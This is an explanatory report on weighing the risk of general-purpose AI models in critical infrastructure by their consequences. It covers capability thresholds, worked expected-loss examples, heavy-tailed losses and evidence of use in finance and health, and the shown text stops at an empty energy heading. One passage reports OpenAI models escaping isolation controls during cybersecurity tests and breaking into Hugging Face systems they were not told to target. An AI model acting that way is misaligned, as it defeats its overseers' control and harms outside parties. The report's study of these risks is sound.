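# Consequence-weighted risk of general-purpose AI models in critical infrastructure

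## What is the argument for weighing AI errors by their consequences?

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. The same model can draft an email, summarise a patient's notes or suggest which valve to close. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, payments and hospitals. The American definition, as worded in OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things*, covers virtual as well as physical assets, and private companies make up 80 percent of the owners and operators.

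Engineers in these industries distinguish office computing from operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment such as turbines and breakers. A model's wrong answer usually results in a bad document in an office system, but in OT it can make equipment move. This can happen even if the model sends no commands itself, because an engineer may follow its advice.

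Several organisations are involved when a model is used in critical infrastructure. The developer trains and supplies the model. An integrator builds a product on top of it, such as an assistant for control-room staff. The operator runs the power grid or hospital and uses the product there. In EU law, the developer is the "provider" of the model and the operator is usually the "deployer". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, adds the companies that host and run models for others, and urges governments to make each party secure the systems it controls.

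The argument for weighing AI errors by their consequences is that some errors do much more harm than others. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast a model's failure at a bank, which might give someone an unneeded fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cut off the power or the water. This somewhat understates the risk at banks, which also run payment systems that whole economies need. The difference in harm depends more on how the AI is used than on the sector.

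### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Most large developers decide how much protection a model needs by testing what it can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that commits the developer to extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development until they are.

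His main example of a "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious person without specialist training well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model has that ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The ideal test would give novices basic equipment and access to the model, and compare them with a control group that had no access. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers mostly rely on easier substitutes, such as biology questions, because a model that does badly on those would make a poor weapons adviser. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for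 AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six candidate tripwires, all of which are abilities.

The approach was already spreading by then. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. They most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

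Even ability has proved hard to assess. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it reported that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic and led the rewriting, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would visibly cross.

Capability thresholds are difficult to apply to infrastructure because the developer chooses a catastrophe in advance, then checks whether the model could help cause it. In a hospital or a control room, the consequences of the same ability can change with the job. Karnofsky himself designed if-then commitments for dangers that people can prevent in advance, and thought them a poor fit for harm that accumulates over many smaller incidents. He also wrote that "No AI risk is only about AI" in the appendix to the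 Carnegie Endowment paper.

### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

A developer tests a model before release. An integrator then writes the instructions, chooses the data and connects the tools, and after that an operator decides who will act on the output. A homework helper and a control-room assistant may use identical weights, in which case they also share the same scores on any test the developer ran on the model alone.

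Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general point in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their best example is the phishing email. Its text reads like any other email that asks someone to click a link, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never given to the model. Mistakes are similar. If a model names the wrong breaker, its answer reads the same whether a student or a dispatcher asked.

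Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, however, and said that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also allowed that studying models makes sense where people rely too heavily on flawed advice, because tests can measure how often a model gives wrong answers. A reply to them, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety work belongs at the model and some at the deployment, and that blanket rules favoring either are unhelpful. That seems right for ordinary errors. Testing a model can help estimate how often it will be wrong, at least on questions like those in the test, but not how serious the consequences would be.

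Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that capability tests show that an ability exists, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. They call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". They are concerned with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but the distinction also applies to errors in critical infrastructure. Older safety engineering already works this way. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), industries such as nuclear power and defence have for six decades used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to operate "in a given context".

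### The argument in steps

A model's deployment context is what the model is used for, together with the environment, permissions and safeguards around it.

1. The risk of a deployment depends on how likely a harmful error is and on how much harm it does.
2. The deployment context largely fixes how much harm an error does.
3. Developers' thresholds track what a model can do, and take little account of where operators use it.
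4. An operator can move a model into a context where errors do more harm without changing the model.
5. So risk can rise while the model crosses no threshold.

A standard definition of risk combines likelihood with consequence, though people disagree about whether multiplying the two gives a sound measure.

The claim that context largely determines the harm from an error is empirical. Models differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as the number. A plausible recommendation with a single wrong digit is harder to catch than an absurd one, so some of the severity comes from the model. Context also affects how likely harm is. A second engineer in the control room who checks every step may lower the likelihood, while situations unlike anything in the model's tests may raise it.

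Not every developer relies on capability thresholds alone. METR records that NVIDIA sorts risk by intended use and level of autonomy as well as by capability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to define risk tiers by capability, but lets them add other measures, including estimates of risk.

An operator can clearly move an unchanged model into a more dangerous job, but how often operators do so is a separate question. The conclusion is only that risk *can* rise. Showing that it *is* rising would require evidence that operators are putting these models into consequential jobs and that the checks they add do not offset the higher stakes. Pendleton and colleagues believe that adoption in American infrastructure is moving faster than the safeguards.

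A more capable model may cross a threshold for cyberattack and also make fewer mistakes in a control room. Crossing the threshold would then require more protection just as the risk from ordinary error fell.

### A worked example

Suppose a model that gets 1 percent of its outputs wrong is used for two jobs. In the first, it answers customers' questions. In the second, it recommends switching steps on a power grid (opening and closing breakers to reroute power or isolate a line for repair). All figures are illustrative, not taken from a real deployment.

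| | Customer replies | Grid-switching recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors a year, at 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of errors that get past a human check | 100% (no check) | 2% |
| Errors a year that take effect | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Loss from each | $20 | $5 million |
| Expected loss a year | $20,000 | $1 million |

The grid job has fifty times the expected loss of the customer-reply job, even though it involves a hundredth as many outputs and a human check catches 98% of its errors. The gap is wider per output, with an expected loss of $1,000 for a switching recommendation and 20 cents for a customer reply.

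Even if a better model cut the error rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, the grid job would still have an expected loss of $100,000, five times that of the customer replies at the old rate. To reduce the grid job's expected loss to $20,000 with the original model, the human check could miss only one error in 2,500, instead of the current one in 50.

At an average of 0.2 harmful errors a year, or about one every five years, the utility would suffer none in roughly four years out of five. Its managers could run the system for some time, see no losses and wrongly conclude that the check works perfectly.

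The $1 million is the total expected loss with the model in use, not the loss the model adds, because engineers make switching errors too. If the staff had erred 2 percent of the time without the model, under the same check and with the same losses, the expected loss would have been $2 million and the model would have halved it. AI Snake Oil recommends this kind of comparison, which it calls marginal risk, for decisions about releasing models, and it is just as necessary here. A large expected loss is a reason to examine a deployment closely, but whether the deployment is a mistake depends on what it replaces.

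### Errors, attacks and loss of control

The example concerns ordinary error. An authorised person uses the model for its intended job and the output is wrong, but nobody is trying to cause harm and the model pursues no aim of its own. Other dangers from AI in infrastructure get more attention and need different treatment.

Misuse and cyberattack involve someone who wants to cause damage. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, Sabin (2026) reported on research into that threat in October. An attacker chooses a target partly for the harm it will do, so an attack can become more likely as the stakes rise, whereas a model is no more likely to transpose two digits because they refer to a substation.

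Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI's models recently showed how this might begin. During internal cybersecurity tests, they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had told them to target. The line between loss of control and ordinary error is not perfectly clear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions" and think that either could cause loss of control. A pure malfunction that people can notice and correct is an ordinary error, though it can still do harm.

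### Who has to do the sum

The arithmetic in the example is simple, but no single organisation has all the inputs. The developer can measure the 1 percent, but on its own test questions, not on this grid. The integrator knows how its product presents a recommendation to the engineer who checks it. The operator knows how many recommendations it acts on in a year, and could find out how often its staff approve a bad one. It also has the best idea of what an outage costs, but has some reason to underestimate it because customers bear much of that cost.

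Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of human oversight for AI that acts in the physical world, and match them to infrastructure sectors partly by the severity of the consequences. Somebody would still have to rate the severity for each deployment. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported in September that New York was auditing how its utilities use AI. An audit can establish whether anyone has calculated the expected loss from a given deployment. It is still unclear whether the developer, the integrator, the operator or the state must calculate that loss before a utility switches the model on.

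## Is likelihood times consequence a sound measure of AI risk?

Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives an expected loss, the average yearly loss over a very long run. This measure works well for survivable errors that happen often enough to be counted, but badly for rare disasters, which are the main reason to worry about AI in critical infrastructure.

### The formula and its relatives

An analyst lists the scenarios in which a deployment could go wrong, estimates a yearly probability *p* and a loss *x* for each, and adds up the products:

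Expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives an amount of money per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, treats this as one of several ways to measure risk.

Nuclear engineers use the definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Risk is the full set of answers, listed as triplets (scenario, probability, consequence) with probability and consequence kept separate. They found "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the American nuclear regulator has also used the triplets.

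Kaplan and Garrick also addressed the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They added an "other" category for scenarios nobody had thought of, and estimated its probability partly from the fact that none had happened yet. That fact is much weaker evidence of a low probability for an AI model released a few months ago than for a reactor design with decades of operation.

The US Department of Homeland Security splits likelihood in two, so that risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. For a flood, the threat is the chance that the river reaches a certain height, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails, and the consequence is the damage. In the grid-switching example, the model's errors were the threat, and the share of them that got past the human check was the vulnerability.

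The EU AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, a definition that does not require multiplying the two.

### Rare disasters disappear into the average

A 1 percent chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $10,000. A large utility could pay the $1 million out of its maintenance budget, but a $10 billion loss might bankrupt it and leave customers or the government with most of the bill.

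Losses even out over many deployments when they are small and frequent, but not when they are rare and very large. A company with a thousand deployments, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million loss, can expect about ten losses a year and budget $10 million for them. If each deployment instead has a one-in-a-million annual chance of a $10 billion loss, the budget is still $10 million, but on average the company loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. Losses also even out only if they are independent, and deployments that share a model may fail together.

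Economists can correct the formula by giving large losses extra weight, so that losing $10 billion counts as more than 10,000 times as bad as losing $1 million. Kaplan and Garrick allowed this but warned that reducing a risk to one number loses a great deal of information. The result also depends on who chooses the weights, since an operator and its customers would probably choose different ones.

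### Some losses have no stable average

The average loss settles on a stable value only if very large losses are rare enough. In many records, the chance of a loss bigger than *x* falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α, where α is called the tail index. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded losses never settles, because sooner or later one loss is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

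With an α of 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about twice as much to the average as the step below it.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects tail index estimates from many fields. The index is between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses and about the same for nuclear accidents. For banks' operational losses, such as those from staff mistakes and failed systems, it ranges from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight estimates are below 1, which implies an infinite mean, though only two are clearly below it. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 were mostly of the infinite-mean type, whatever the business sector.

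Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models even though no loss can exceed all the money in the world. They argue that these models often fit the data better, and that capping losses can give unstable or misleading results. With a cap, the average depends heavily on a guess about the worst case. For example, if losses start at $1 million and α is 0.7, the average is about $24 million with a cap of $1 billion and about $103 million with a cap of $100 billion.

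*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be certain a real dataset has an infinite mean. Too few losses from AI errors in infrastructure have been recorded to estimate their tail index. Banks' operational losses are probably the closest comparison, and they suggest an operator should not trust an average taken from a few quiet years.

### Uncertain likelihoods can reverse a ranking

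Even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). For a new use of AI, a factor of 100 is easy to imagine.

Suppose an operator wants to know which of two deployments to fix first. Deployment A has a well-measured 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million loss, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Deployment B could cause a $500 million loss, but experts can only place the yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. B's expected loss could therefore be as low as $5,000 a year, a twentieth of A's, or as high as $500,000, five times A's.

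Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a state of knowledge, and thought it most useful where there are no frequencies to count. On their approach, the analyst spreads probability over the whole range of B's likelihood. If the spread is even on a logarithmic scale, B's expected loss is about $107,000, almost the same as A's. That is a legitimate answer, but a different spread would change it. The two deployments need different treatment despite their similar expected losses. The operator knows enough about A to repair it, but it may be worth learning more about B first.

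### The factors are not independent

At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council reviewed six of the models and methods that the Department of Homeland Security uses to analyse risk. The reviewers thought threat, vulnerability and consequence were a good way to organise information. The department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes drew on long records and were close to the state of the art. For terrorism, the reviewers called the product of the three factors "not an adequate calculation tool". Terrorists look for weak points, so guarding one target can send them to another. A change in vulnerability therefore changes the threat. Outside natural disasters, the reviewers found no method yet adequate to support decisions, because the department had not tested validity or reliability. They suggested models in which attackers respond to defences, such as those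 from game theory. Two years earlier, Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had questioned whether the formula could guide spending on protection.

An ordinary model error resembles a flood in that no adversary causes it. But people adapt to floods too, and the National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages building on the flood plain, which raises the damage when water gets through. Engineers who have had months of good advice from a model may likewise check it less carefully. In the grid-switching example, a tenfold cut in the model's errors would not reduce the number that get past review if the reviewers then missed ten times as large a share of them.

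Likelihood and consequence can also be linked when nobody adapts. Suppose a model makes 900 recommendations a year in routine conditions and 100 in emergencies. It is wrong 0.5 percent of the time in routine conditions and 5.5 percent in emergencies, which makes ten errors a year. Reviewers miss 2 percent of errors, and each missed error costs $1 million in routine conditions or $41 million in an emergency. Across all recommendations, the average error rate is 1 percent and the average stake is $5 million, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $1 million a year. Calculating the two groups separately gives $4.6 million.

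Separate scenarios therefore fix this problem, and the formula still works. Adaptation is harder because the numbers change after the analyst has estimated them. The operator has to keep measuring how often its reviewers miss an error instead of relying on the figure from the trial.

### Risk matrices are usually worse

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying likelihood by consequence. This table turns ratings such as "unlikely" and "severe" into a priority level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller one. Two people can also rate the same risk in opposite ways, because the categories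 require personal judgment.

Suppose a matrix rates any probability under 1 percent and any loss under $10 million as low. A 0.9 percent chance of losing $9 million is low on both scales. A 2 percent chance of losing $50,000 is high on the probability scale, so it gets higher priority, even though its expected loss is $1,000, compared with $81,000 for the first risk.

These errors are most common when the rarest events do the most damage. Cox showed that a risk matrix can then be "worse than useless", giving worse results than random choice. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* calls this pattern common in terrorism assessments. It is also common in infrastructure, where small faults happen every week and regional blackouts are rare. Cox judged rankings against probability times consequence, so his results are not an argument against multiplying the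 two. An operator who replaces the product with a coloured matrix usually gets a less accurate measure.

### Alternatives to a single number

A loss-exceedance curve gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount in a year, for every amount. Kaplan and Garrick called it the risk curve. To draw one, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. These figures are invented:

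| Scenario | Chance a year | Loss | Contribution to expected loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work order | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | 22.01% |
| Local outage | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | 2.01% |
| Regional outage | 0.01% | $500 million | $50,000 | 0.01% |

The expected loss is $170,000 a year. A regulator who saw only that figure would miss the 1-in-10,000 chance of a regional outage, which the last column shows. Analysts can draw separate curves for deaths and for money to avoid putting a price on a life. They can also draw several curves for one deployment to show how unsure they are. But the curves for two deployments may cross, and then somebody has to decide whether frequent small losses are worse than a rare large one.

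An operator can also set probability aside and estimate how much harm the worst possible error could do. If a model advises on only one substation, and separate equipment blocks dangerous switching, the worst case may be a local outage. But this estimate assumes that the safeguards work, and safeguards can fail under conditions they were designed to withstand. Engineers designed the New Orleans levees for a storm surge of a chosen severity, but the National Research Council reports that parts of the system collapsed at lower water levels during Hurricane Katrina because the soil underneath was weaker than expected.

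Other methods are meant for deep uncertainty, where experts do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. A robust decision works out acceptably under all the plausible assumptions. Suppose again that an operator runs deployment B, and that an independent check would cost $40,000 a year and remove 90 percent of the expected loss. If B's expected loss is $5,000, the check wastes $35,500 a year. If it is $500,000, going without the check costs a net $410,000 a year. An operator who wants to keep the largest possible regret small would buy the check, without settling on a probability. The range of plausible probabilities still matters, because the check would never pay for itself if nobody believed that the probability could be higher than 1 in 20,000.

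Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and reported growing agreement that assessing AI risk requires several models rather than one. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order, and a decision often requires only that ranking.

A threshold on consequence alone is even simpler. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold helps regulators decide which deployments to examine closely, because nobody can avoid scrutiny by supplying an optimistic estimate of likelihood. In critical infrastructure, however, it might catch nearly everything, since most of a grid operator's software could conceivably contribute to a billion-dollar blackout. The law also still requires a judgment about likelihood, because,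 as Jackson and colleagues describe it, it covers risks that could "plausibly" contribute to such an event.

In one compromise, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the results would depend less on guesses about attackers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends another, a series of methods that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. The methods range from simple worst cases to full risk curves, so an operator could start with the simpler ones and move to the more detailed ones as evidence comes in.

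### The comparison with not using AI

Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation; people accept a risk for its benefits, and only if they cannot get the same benefits more safely. Critics of nuclear power had said they could never trust a risk analysis that might have left something out. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that every analysis leaves something out, but pointed out that this is equally true of analyses of the alternatives to reactors. The alternatives to an AI model, such as an engineer with a paper manual or twenty-year-old control software, also make mistakes.

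This is a good reply to anyone who wants certainty before using AI, but it does not make the options equal. The older system has years of incident reports, and many of its surprises have already happened, while most of the AI system's are still to come.

The operator should also compare the whole curves. An AI system might halve the number of small mistakes but make a large one more likely, for instance if staff forget how to work without it.

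The baseline is best measured before the model goes live. Jackson and colleagues warn that cyberattacks carried out without AI will become harder to find, which will make it harder to estimate how much AI adds to cyberattacks. Control rooms will have the same problem once every shift works with an AI assistant.

### What likelihood data recent estimates had

Researchers have recently begun to apply quantitative risk assessment to AI, though mostly to attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that, without precedents, early estimates must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers. Specialists disagree, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes a procedure for narrowing extreme differences between assessors.

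In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate risk by multiplying how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain follows, and the harm at the end. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask how AI would change each part. The result can be a point on an exceedance curve, such as an X percent chance of more than $Y in damage a year.

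In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this method on nine kinds of cyberattack, including attacks that disrupt infrastructure. They had little data on likelihood, because attackers publish almost nothing and victims often don't disclose attacks. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a discussion between them. For the other eight, the researchers prompted language models to simulate experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. The models' estimates also had less uncertainty.

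The estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without it in seven of the nine cases, and lower in the other two. Part of the drop in those two cases came from the simulated experts' view that the AI tools of the day might hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average further. Some of the apparent fall in risk therefore reflected only a change in how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

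*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. These networks can represent links between factors that multiplying likelihood by consequence leaves out, but analysts have to estimate those links. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have ten possible pairings and ten factors have 45, and that most current risk models assume the factors are independent, which is rarely justified. They add that many estimates are lower bounds because they cover only some of the scenarios. Nobody can test the estimates against outcomes, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

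Ordinary errors should be easier to study than attacks. A model that advises a control room makes recommendations steadily, and staff soon learn whether many of them were right. An operator could record these results, along with the mistakes that reviewers catch, from the first day and would soon have good estimates of small, frequent losses. It would still have to rely on judgment to estimate the probability of a regional outage, because most operators will never have had one that a model caused.

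## Where are general-purpose models already used in energy, finance, health and industrial control?

Risk rises as the argument describes only if operators give these models consequential work. Operators in finance and health already do, usually with a person reviewing the model's output before it takes effect. In energy, the best-documented use is searching documents. Some industrial operators reportedly give models much more consequential work than that, but nobody has published a count of how many do.

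### From answering questions to acting alone

An error does harm sooner, and with fewer chances to catch it, when fewer steps separate the model's output from the outside world.

| Use | What must happen before an error does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering staff questions | An employee believes the answer and acts on it | Searching a nuclear plant's documents |
| Drafting | Someone approves a faulty draft | Writing up a medical consultation |
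| Recommending an action | The person in charge follows bad advice | Suggesting another diagnosis |
| Acting with approval | Someone approves a bad action | Preparing a payment for release |
| Acting alone | Nothing, unless another system blocks it | Replying to a bank's customers |

The scale measures directness, not how much harm an error could cause. A wrong answer about a reactor procedure could do far more damage than a mistake by a bot that replies to bank customers by itself.

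Siemens and other makers of control equipment sell AI assistants that draft control code. An engineer approves the code once, and a controller may then run it thousands of times unsupervised. This use is hard to classify as either human-reviewed or autonomous, because a fault the engineer misses can cause damage as directly as an action the model took alone.

Many adoption figures also include narrow machine learning, such as models that only score loan applications or forecast electricity demand. These models can fail badly too, but developers do not sell the same demand forecaster to banks and hospitals. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, defines AI so broadly that its *Special topic – Artificial intelligence* includes regression, a statistical method used since the nineteenth century.

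### Finance

Finance has the best survey evidence. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), published on 26 October, presents the fourth survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey found 86 percent adoption, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). But it covers "artificial intelligence and machine learning", so a firm with nothing newer than a credit-scoring model can count as an adopter.

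In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 percent of firms already used AI, but foundation models (roughly the same as general-purpose models) made up only 17 percent of the uses they reported.

In 2026, the firms were asked about agents, which are AI systems, now usually built on language models, that use other software to carry out a task in several steps. Eighty percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

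About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2 percent is about two firms. The firms reported on themselves, and they may not all mean the same thing by "high autonomy". A bank with one agent that sorts incoming mail counts as much towards the 80 percent as a bank with hundreds of agents. The survey is good evidence that agents are common in British finance and that firms seldom let them act freely, but much weaker evidence about how many important decisions the agents influence. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that firms consider most important.

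According to EBA (2025), 55 percent of the EU banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, most commonly to detect and report suspicious activity and to assist customers. The figure is meant to exclude narrow models, but banks have long used such models to detect fraud, and some may have counted them.

Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) describes a firm whose bot handles about 75 percent of client queries from start to finish, at any hour. It warns that the bot needs strong controls because of risks such as hallucinations (made-up statements). This is the clearest example of AI acting alone in finance, and it is much like the customer-reply job in the worked example, where errors were frequent but did little harm.

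### Health: advice in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool runs in the background of the electronic medical record. When a clinician completes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but they can then continue without changing anything.

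*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians had an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent of visits with it.

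The tool's results depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same share as among colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then kept GPT-4o as the underlying model but made the software faster, adjusted its instructions and coached clinicians who ignored it, and the share fell to 20 percent.

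One reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the study and some of its employees co-wrote it. Another is that two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The raters also judged written records, which the tool prompts clinicians to make fuller, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

A later trial of the same tool measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of cases with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.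 The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Most patients would have recovered anyway, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect.

Neither study found a case in which the tool's advice caused harm. But the trial's experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, and judged 4.2 percent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and nearly 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, including at least 521 in which the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Unlike the human check in the grid-switching example, which only stopped errors, the one in these clinics also stopped a lot of good advice.

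In the 2025 study, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts did not yet display reliably, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### Health: invented text in transcripts

Doctors also use AI to write up consultations. The best-known warning about this concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper does little except transcribe and translate speech, so it counts as general-purpose mainly because companies build it into many products.

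*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The paper classed 38 percent of these invented passages as harmful, for example because they added violence or a health condition. The problem was somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, possibly because they pause for longer. The recordings were research interviews in which people retold Cinderella or described pictures, so the 1 percent figure does not measure the error rate in medical visits.

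Hospitals were using Whisper even though OpenAI had advised against using it in "high-risk domains". Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Schellmann also co-wrote the academic study. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and required clinicians to approve each note, but it erased the original audio, so a doctor who suspected that the tool had invented something could check the note only against memory.

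Whisper improved quickly. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested 187 recordings for which it had invented text, and it did so again for only 12. Services from five other companies invented nothing on the same recordings, although the comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had chosen recordings on which it had failed. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, still produced text for 40.3 percent of clips that contained no speech, though such clips are a much harsher test than an interview with pauses.

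AI "scribes" now turn conversations into structured medical notes, which offer more chances for error than transcripts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the 565 notes. Some notes of telephone calls described physical examinations that could not have happened. In another consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given although the doctor had withdrawn it.

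Fox and colleagues warn against taking the 31.3 percent at face value. In a sample of the notes, between 28 and 97 percent contained a failure, depending on how strict a standard they applied. The products also had no access to patients' records, which in a real clinic might have supplied some of the details the products invented. Doctors' notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. If those figures are right, the scribe added about 11 percentage points, though a vendor's study of its own product is not the best source.

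### Energy and industrial control

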